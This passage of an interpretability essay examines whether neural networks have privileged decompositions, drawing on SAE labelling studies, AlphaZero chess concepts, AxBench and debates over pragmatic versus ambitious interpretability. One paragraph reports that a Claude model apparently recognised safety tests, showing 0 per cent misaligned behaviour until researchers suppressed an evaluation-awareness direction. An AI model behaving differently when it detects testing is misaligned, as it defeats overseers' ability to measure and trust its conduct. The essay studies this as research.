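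Another experiment could use an artificial world in which a category that people find unnatural, like "grue", best predicts what happens next. If networks with different designs all learned that category, and stopped learning it when researchers removed its predictive value, their agreement would come from the structure of the data. If they kept learning something closer to "green" even when it predicted less well, their agreement would more likely come from a shared bias.

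## How far human limits shape what is found

Even if separately trained networks learned the same units, human limits could affect which ones researchers find and how they describe them. Researchers may keep the units they can make sense of and ignore the rest. They have to label the ones they keep with words people already know. And if a network's algorithm is too complicated for anyone to follow, they may describe a simpler one instead.

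A poor label does the least damage, because the unit it describes may still explain a great deal. Keeping units because they are easy to interpret is more serious, since they may not explain the network's behaviour any better than the units researchers discarded.

### How language models label features

Nobody can label millions of dictionary entries by hand, so researchers use language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) followed a typical procedure. They picked 200 entries at random from each SAE and showed GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, up to 15 texts that strongly activated each entry. The model wrote a short description of the entry, such as "math expressions". A second copy of the model then read the description and 100 test texts, half of which activated the entry, and predicted which ones did. The score is the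 share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5. If the second copy is right about 45 of the 50 active texts and 45 of the 50 others, the score is 0.9.

The score depends on which texts researchers use. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores for randomly chosen text than for a mixture that included the strongest examples, although SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives. This happens because a label can fit a feature's strongest activations much better than its weak ones, as it does for the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

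An entry can get a low score because it responds to a jumble of unrelated things, or because it responds to a definite pattern that English has no short phrase for. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers who keep only high-scoring entries will discard both kinds.

### Readable features in random networks

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so its features can't be learned concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used such networks to test how well a good labelling score indicates a learned concept. They trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

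| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Initial | They used the weights from before training |
| Randomised | They replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the average and spread of each weight matrix |
| Randomised except for embeddings | They did the same but kept the learned vectors that stand for tokens |
| Noise control | They kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared |

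The language model Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 entries from each SAE, then processed texts with certain tokens marked and predicted whether those tokens activated the entry. In the largest Pythia model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores on this task, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored somewhat lower than the trained one.

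The noise control suggests where the readable features came from. In a randomised network, the word "bridge" still enters as the same vector each time, and the layers treat it the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find an entry for "bridge", and the label will be correct. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a single matrix. Suppose the input is a sum of feature directions, x = Dz, where z lists the strengths and only a few of them are above zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

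Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same few features are active. The researchers also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, and left open which effect matters more.

The features of the trained and randomised networks did differ in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens, which the researchers measured as entropy. A feature that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits, and one that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0. In trained networks the entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if the features became more abstract. In randomised networks it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way.

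Heap and colleagues' result undermines the inference that if a feature is easy to label, the network learned it. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained networks, and they mention two earlier comparisons that favoured trained networks, one on one-layer transformers and one on transformers that play chess.

Finding readable features in a random network supports observer-relativity less than it may seem to. A feature that responds to "bridge" does so whoever is looking, and the pattern comes from the text. Human limits matter when people keep features because they are readable. That preference could fill a list with features for single words and leave out the abstract features that training produced.

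### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite test. They kept the trained network and made parts of the SAE random. In one version, they set the directions that rebuild the activations to random values and froze them. In another, they did the same with the weights that detect each feature. In a third, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

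| SAE for a layer of Gemma-2-2B | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.58 |
| Fixed random detectors | 0.60 |

An SAE whose directions stayed near their random starting points scored 0.88 on labelling, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE of the same type. The researchers conclude that current measures aren't enough to confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features.

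However, "near" allows a lot of learning here. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point r can have the form

0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, so training can choose u from an enormous range. If u is a real feature, the entry has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. The completely fixed versions are a stricter test, and they explained much less of the variance. They also did worse when researchers used SAE entries to change one fact about a city without changing others. With fixed random directions the editing score was about 0.6, against roughly 0.73 for the fully trained SAE. These measures therefore do detect some of what training contributes, while the labelling score hardly separated the fully trained SAE from the one that stayed near its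 starting point.

### What SAEs leave unexplained

Some units never reach the labelling stage, because the SAE doesn't find them. The best SAE in the table leaves 15 per cent of the variance unexplained, and those for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 per cent. Neither figure measures how much of the computation is missing. The J-space experiments showed that a small share of the variance can have a large effect on the answers.

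Researchers can also put the reconstructed activations back into the model and see how much worse it predicts text. Heap and colleagues report

(loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

where "zeros" means deleting the layer's activations altogether. This can make the damage look small. Suppose the normal loss is 3, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.2 and the loss with zeros is 11. The ratio is only 0.025, but an increase of 0.2 means that the model gives the correct next token about 18 per cent less probability on average. The denominator is large because deleting a whole layer's activations wrecks the model.

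Korznikov and colleagues tested which features SAEs miss, using artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, one type of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems realistic for language, the TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent and the other three types recovered 7 to 9 per cent. The recovered features were almost all among the most common.

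The method's limitations, rather than those of its users, can therefore make rare features disappear before anyone judges whether they make sense.

Human preferences can also enter earlier, when people design the network. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model trained with a limit on how many neurons can be active at once. Its neurons scored 0.866 on automatic labelling, compared with 0.667 for a model of the same width without the limit. Even if people chose the limit to make the network readable, how its neurons respond is a fact about the network. The random-network results still apply, so the score alone doesn't show that the labels describe what the neurons do.

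### Chess concepts that people didn't have

Language models learn from human writing, which makes it hard to tell whether they have concepts that people lack. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, published in 2022, reported that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from its activations. This suggests that those concepts reflect the game and not just human habits of thought, but a search for human concepts cannot reveal concepts that people lack.

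Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts without naming them first. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so the researchers compared the activations along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, with those along a worse one it had considered, z⁻. For each concept they looked for a vector v, other than zero, that minimised

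Σᵢ |vᵢ|, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at each step t

Minimising the sum favours vectors with few non-zero entries. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred plan as in the rejected one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

This produced many candidates, which the researchers filtered as follows:

1. They used positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to favour concepts that it had learned late in training.
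2. They tested whether a concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
3. They tested for novelty by rebuilding each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations, once for its own games and once for grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if its own games always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

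Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both the teaching and the novelty tests.

The novelty test compares AlphaZero's activations on two sets of games, so it does not directly measure what grandmasters understand. A concept could pass because grandmasters seldom reach the positions where it matters, even if they understand it. The researchers therefore also tested whether people could learn from the concepts.

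Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
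| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent correct, where "correct" meant choosing AlphaZero's move. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and the evidence is limited. The puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may just have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. The researchers controlled for general improvement in the student network by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but there was no such comparison for the grandmasters. The thirteen concepts had already passed a test of whether a machine could learn them, so we can't infer from them how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

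The grandmasters also learned how to play certain positions, not how AlphaZero computes its moves. They may have learned the content of a representation but nothing about its vehicle or the algorithm that uses it.

### New words for machine concepts

One of these puzzles shows how little a label may convey. AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works only because the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king, and White would otherwise be losing.

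The researchers describe the concept behind this puzzle as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces. This description would fit much good chess play. They admit that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts, and suggest that a truly novel concept may need a new term.

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim make this proposal more generally in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and argue that we should invent words for the machine concepts we need to learn.

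If researchers rejected a unit only because they had no short name for it, they could correct that bias by coining one. A concept that takes a paragraph to describe in English could then take one word, as with Goodman's "grue".

But knowing a word isn't enough to know when to apply it. The grandmasters got better at finding the moves without names for the concepts, and someone who learned only a name would gain nothing. A useful test of a new word is whether people who have studied some examples can use it to predict new cases. If they can, the concept was merely unfamiliar.

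### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

People might be unable to understand some concepts even with good examples and new words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a network uses it but nobody can translate it into terms that people understand. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that alien concepts don't matter much. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it.

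They allow people plenty of help, including time, memory aids and other tools. They also separate two claims about concepts. The stronger claim is that humans and networks learn the same concepts by themselves, which would leave little to translate. Optimism needs only the weaker claim that, even if networks learn different concepts, people could come to understand them with the right explanation.

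Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they give no arguments that the principle is true. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the weak form of the principle is true, which is a reason to hope it is true, but not evidence for it. They also draw an analogy with computers, following the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can run any other computer's programs, given enough time and memory, so perhaps any sufficiently capable mind can understand any other of the same class. They leave defining these classes to future work.

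The analogy is weak because a person could carry out every step of a network's arithmetic with pencil and paper and might still not understand the result. For a model with 8 billion weights, computing a single token this way would take about 250 years, at one multiplication per weight and one per second. To support the principle, we need a reason to think that people can grasp a shorter account of what the network does.

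Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an explanation should be relatively short, for instance that its length should grow more slowly than the number of weights. Explanations of very different lengths meet this condition. For a model with a trillion weights, an explanation whose length in bits is the square root of the number of weights would take a million bits, or about 20,000 words of plain text. An explanation whose length is the number of weights to the power of 0.9 would also meet the condition, but it would fill several thousand books.

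Failures to explain a network could have several causes, and only some of them would involve human limits.

| What researchers might find | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| No short description predicts the behaviour | The network has no simple algorithm for anyone to find |
| A short description exists, but no practical search finds it | All reasoners with limited time have the same problem |
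| Other learners can use a short description to predict new cases, but people can't, even after long training | The obstacle is a human limit |

A network that had memorised a million random telephone numbers would be an example of the first case. The third case would be the best evidence that alien concepts exist, and if those concepts accounted for much of what a network does, they would count against even the weak principle. The two chess concepts on which grandmasters got worse don't come close to meeting this standard, because each player saw only a few puzzles for each concept and had little time to study.

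The principle allows people unlimited time, so those who fail to learn a concept in one year might still learn it in ten. Researchers could make the principle testable by fixing a training period, a set of tools and a required level of accuracy beforehand.

### Limits that all practical reasoners share

Searching for the best explanation can be impossible in practice for any mind or machine with limited time. Suppose researchers want to find the smallest set of attention heads sufficient for a behaviour in a model with 100 heads. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, or about 10³⁰. A machine that tested a billion billion sets per second would need about 40,000 years to try them all.

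Some problems of this kind may have faster solutions than trying everything, but computer scientists have reason to doubt that all of them do. A problem is NP-hard if a fast general method for solving it would also give a fast method for a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Korznikov and colleagues note that finding the best sparse dictionary is NP-hard. In a 2024 paper, Federico Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the search for circuits are also intractable, even in plain multi-layer perceptrons.

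These results mean that researchers have to use shortcuts, such as removing one connection at a time, and different shortcuts can lead to different circuits. The unlimited reasoner discussed earlier could search every set, but no physical observer can do so for a large enough network, so a Martian with a faster computer would also need shortcuts. Which circuit is found could therefore depend on the method without depending on anything peculiar to human minds.

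Hardness results describe the worst cases, and trained networks may be easier. Sparse dictionary learning is NP-hard in general, but the TopK SAE recovered nearly all the features in the artificial data where they were equally common. Researchers can only find out whether real networks are also easy cases by studying those networks.

Finding an explanation can also be much harder than checking or understanding it. Once someone proposes a circuit, testing whether it gives the right answers on a thousand prompts takes only a thousand runs. Showing that no smaller circuit would work may still require an enormous search. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on the difference between finding and understanding, since people might be able to understand an explanation that was very hard to find.

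### When AI systems do the interpreting

AI systems could search more widely than people and keep track of far more units at once. If they chose different units from the ones people had chosen for the same question, that would suggest human memory or patience had affected the earlier results. Choosing the same units would make such an effect less likely.

The labelling studies described above can't settle this, because they automated only part of the work. An SAE chose the units, and a language model then named them in English. *Sparse Transformer* cites earlier findings that automatic labelling scores agree closely with human judgements. That agreement makes the scores useful to researchers, but it is only weak evidence that the labelling is independent of human judgement, since the models learned their words and many of their categories from people.

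In both studies, the same language model wrote the descriptions and applied them. If the model misreads a phrase in the same way each time, a description could score well and still mislead a human reader. A more capable model might also be able to apply a long, complicated description that GPT-4o-mini couldn't follow. The score therefore depends on the interpreter's abilities, just as it would if people applied the descriptions.

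The student version of AlphaZero is a better example of a non-human learner. It learned concepts from positions and moves, without words or human games, and it improved on positions it hadn't seen. But it shared its design and early training with the network that taught it, so its success may depend on having internal representations similar to that network's.

A stronger experiment would let several interpreters choose their own units in the same network, with the same data and allowed interventions. Researchers would score them on how well they predicted the effects of changing the network's activations, without requiring them to describe the units in words. Some interpreters could learn from human text and others only from activations and outputs. Researchers could also vary how much memory each one had. Units that all of them chose would be good candidates for privileged abstractions.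 If interpreters stopped choosing a unit as their memory increased, its appeal would have come at least partly from their limits. If only the interpreters trained on human text chose it, human concepts would be the more likely cause.

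## Whether the purpose decides which decomposition is right

Two interpreters with the same abilities and data might still choose different units if they had different jobs to do. One might want to detect texts about the Golden Gate Bridge, and the other to make a model mention the bridge. This suggests another argument against privileged abstractions:

1. Different purposes favour different decompositions of the same network.
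2. No purpose is privileged over the others.
3. Therefore no decomposition is privileged.

The argument doesn't rely on human limits, so it would apply equally to Martians with several purposes of their own.

### Explanatory pluralism

Williams and colleagues draw on the philosophy of biology and neuroscience to question whether a network has one true decomposition. Philosophers of mechanism explain a phenomenon by finding the parts and activities that together produce it. One of them, Carl Craver, emphasises that mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuron's firing may be a single step in an explanation of a reflex, but it also has its own mechanism, which involves ion channels opening and closing. Neither level is the only real mechanism, and Williams and colleagues say that which level matters most depends largely on what researchers want to do.

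Nested levels fit together easily, but some decompositions cut across each other, so that neither is a finer version of the other. An electrician groups a car's headlamps with its battery and alternator, while a mechanic repairing crash damage groups the left headlamp with the left wheel and the bumper. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell defends explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models of the same system, each suited to a different aim. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention in a particular research context.

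Angela Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that the world contains many overlapping causal patterns, and that a good explanation describes one that meets its audience's needs. Joshi and colleagues cite the book as a forerunner of pragmatic approaches to interpretability. Audiences may ask different questions, or they may ask the same question but differ in what they can understand. Only the second difference makes the best explanation observer-relative in the strict sense.

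### Best for every purpose, or best for one

The argument's conclusion could mean that no decomposition is best for every purpose, which follows if the purposes really conflict. It could also mean that even for a single purpose, the best decomposition depends on who is asking, which doesn't follow. No footwear is best for both sprinting and climbing ice, but crampons grip ice better than slippers whoever wears them. The first reading is compatible with some abstractions being privileged, because an abstraction is privileged only for explaining a particular thing.

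Joshi and colleagues offer a way to state a purpose precisely. They ask researchers to name an estimand, the quantity that would answer their question, and they distinguish three levels of question. For a model that refuses some requests, these are:

- Do certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses?
- Does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
- On one prompt where the model complied, would a particular change have made it refuse?

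Evidence that answers one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer another. But once two researchers agree on the question, the prompts and the interventions, their interests no longer affect the answer, just as they don't affect conditional irrelevance.

For some purposes, the best decomposition still depends on the observer. "Understanding the model" is too vague to determine an estimand, so two people who share that aim can rank decompositions differently. Other purposes are explicitly about helping people. The best decomposition for helping an auditor find a fault within a day depends on the auditor's memory and training, so a different auditor might need a different one.

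### Promiscuous and perspectival realism

Some philosophers accept many decompositions and remain realists. John Dupré defends such a position, which he calls promiscuous realism, in *The Disorder of Things* (1993). Botanists long put garlic and onions in the lily family, but this grouping is of little use to a cook. The botanist and the cook use different similarities among plants because their interests differ, but both kinds of similarity exist regardless of those interests.

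Applied to networks, promiscuous realism gives up uniqueness but keeps existence. It leaves open whether any decomposition is superior for a given explanandum.

Michela Massimi's *Perspectival Realism* (2022) deals with a harder case, in which scientific models seem to contradict each other. The liquid-drop model treats an atomic nucleus as a drop of fluid, which helps explain how a heavy nucleus stretches and splits. The shell model puts protons and neutrons in discrete energy levels, which explains why nuclei with 50 or 82 neutrons are unusually stable. Massimi holds that scientists always work from a historical and cultural perspective but can still gain knowledge of phenomena that don't depend on that perspective.

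Dupré's view fits cases where researchers sort the same activations differently, since the sortings needn't conflict. Massimi's is more relevant when researchers make conflicting claims about how a network works. SAE users and probe users start from different assumptions, but if they disagree about what changing an activation will do, either side can run the experiment.

### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

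Experiments can test how far different purposes favour different units in real networks. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on two tasks, detecting a concept and steering a model towards it. They took 500 concepts from published labels for SAE features in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. For each concept, they generated 144 training texts, half of them containing the concept.

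For detection, the methods had to separate new texts with the concept from texts without it. Some of the texts without it were deliberately confusing because they used a related word in another sense. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher value than a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

For steering, the researchers changed the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (a), following the instruction (b) and fluency (c). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

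3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Uses written instructions to a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activations without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
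| SAE feature chosen by label | Uses the entry whose published label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by data | Uses the entry that best separates the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Trains a direction to separate the training texts | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but did worse at steering than the SAE features. Choosing SAE features by how well they separated the training texts greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The best unit for one job can therefore be a poor choice for the other.

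A small example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a layer's activations are

c(1, 0) + n(1, 1)

where c is the strength of the concept and n is the strength of something unrelated. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives exactly c, so the best direction for detection is (1, −1). But adding (1, −1) to the activations raises c by 2 and lowers n by 1, so it also disturbs the unrelated thing. The direction (1, 0) changes only c, which makes it better for steering but worse for detection, because its reading is c + n. Anyone who does the algebra will choose the same direction for each job.

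The conflict between detection and steering in AxBench was less severe than the probe's results suggest. ReFT-r1 detected concepts about as well as the probe and was much better at steering than any other single direction. The probe's weakness at steering therefore came at least partly from how it was trained, and one direction could do both reasonably well.

Prompting was the best way to steer, but a prompt isn't part of the network and doesn't explain how the network produces its answer. A method can therefore be the best for a practical purpose without being an explanation, so success at steering can't by itself settle which units are explanatorily privileged.

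The poor results for SAEs also depended on how researchers chose and labelled the features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for SAE features active mainly in posts with a particular tag and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these features steered the larger Gemma 2 model about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that had scored about 0.6 on that model in AxBench. Prompting still worked better.

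Jørgensen and Hansen also screened the entries for their effect on the model's output, but this improved steering only modestly. Entries chosen because they matched the texts were already good at steering, which suggests that the two purposes often favour the same units. However, the researchers kept only topics with a well-matched entry, so their result doesn't show that an SAE will have a good steering feature for whatever concept someone needs.

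### The pragmatic turn

SAEs seem more useful when researchers don't know what to look for. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody expected, but work less well than steering vectors and linear probes when researchers already know which concept they are interested in. For instance, SAEs helped researchers discover that models represent whether they know facts about a given person or thing.

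In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, and measure progress with "proxy tasks", objective tests that researchers can run on current models. It would try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading a model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those failed.

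The team gave several reasons. More capable models now show behaviour worth studying, such as detecting when they are being tested, but attempts at complete explanations had made disappointing progress. SAEs still left substantial errors, and networks often compensated when researchers disabled a part. The team had spent months improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations without learning whether this made them more useful. Its prediction that classifiers built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data was also mostly false.

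The Google DeepMind team's main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0 per cent, apparently because it recognised the tests. Anthropic's researchers computed a direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, which raised the rate to about 8 per cent. SAE features did no better. The team concludes that researchers can do valuable work with very incomplete understanding.

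But how to interpret that 8 per cent depends on what the direction represents. If the direction also contained something related to misalignment, subtracting it might have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team mentions this possibility but doesn't think it happened. So even a practical test can require evidence about what a unit represents as well as what effect it has.

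The pragmatic approach to interpretability is compatible with networks having privileged units. In a footnote, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes networks as having some "legible structure", which shows the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics. The team is willing to work with the structure and ignore or limit the heuristics. It calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and says it can't rule out that this would work. Its choice is a judgement about where effort is most useful.

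Proxy tasks can also test explanations directly. If a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with requests it normally refuses. Someone looking for the network's own parts would run the same experiment.

### The case for finding the network's own parts

The two programmes have some of the same supporters. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-authored, describes the aim of carving networks at their joints. Sharkey has also worked on methods that decompose a network's weights instead of its activations. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and the network should need only a few of them on any one input.

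*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, defends the goal of full understanding. The author compares a safety method that works for unknown reasons to fixing software by changing settings until the fault disappears, since nobody can tell when such a fix will stop working. Understanding should be a better guide to future AI systems, which may be very different from today's.

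The author also argues that progress is measurable. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of over two dozen attention heads to explain how a model completes sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit contained more than 1,500 channels. For behaviours of roughly similar complexity, newer circuits need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. But those circuits come from models trained from scratch to have sparse connections, so they don't show that ordinary models have equally simple parts. The author expects that researchers can extend the technique to existing models, but admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests.

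A commenter replied that no person could hold all the details of an AI system in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that could make the answer wrong. This is a serious objection to the idea that people could understand a network completely, but the network could still have privileged parts even if nobody can fully survey them.

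*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers compare interpretability methods with methods that ignore a model's internals, they will keep whichever methods perform best, whether or not those methods produce understanding. In AxBench, for example, that standard would favour prompting as a way to steer models.

Joshi and colleagues see causal analysis as a complement to pragmatic work, because it can help specify when success on a proxy task should carry over to new cases. They cite accurate probes whose directions don't steer reliably, and circuits that fail on unfamiliar inputs. A unit that works only because of a coincidence in the test data may stop working when the data change. Researchers who want to detect deception and those who want to prevent it both need methods that keep working on new inputs. That shared need could lead them to the same units, which would weaken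 the argument's first premise.

There may also be no single decomposition that works on every input, even for one purpose. A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether researchers might find a good explanation for each small region of a network's inputs but none that covers them all. Researchers would then need several decompositions, but the network's behaviour, not anyone's purposes, would determine where each one worked.
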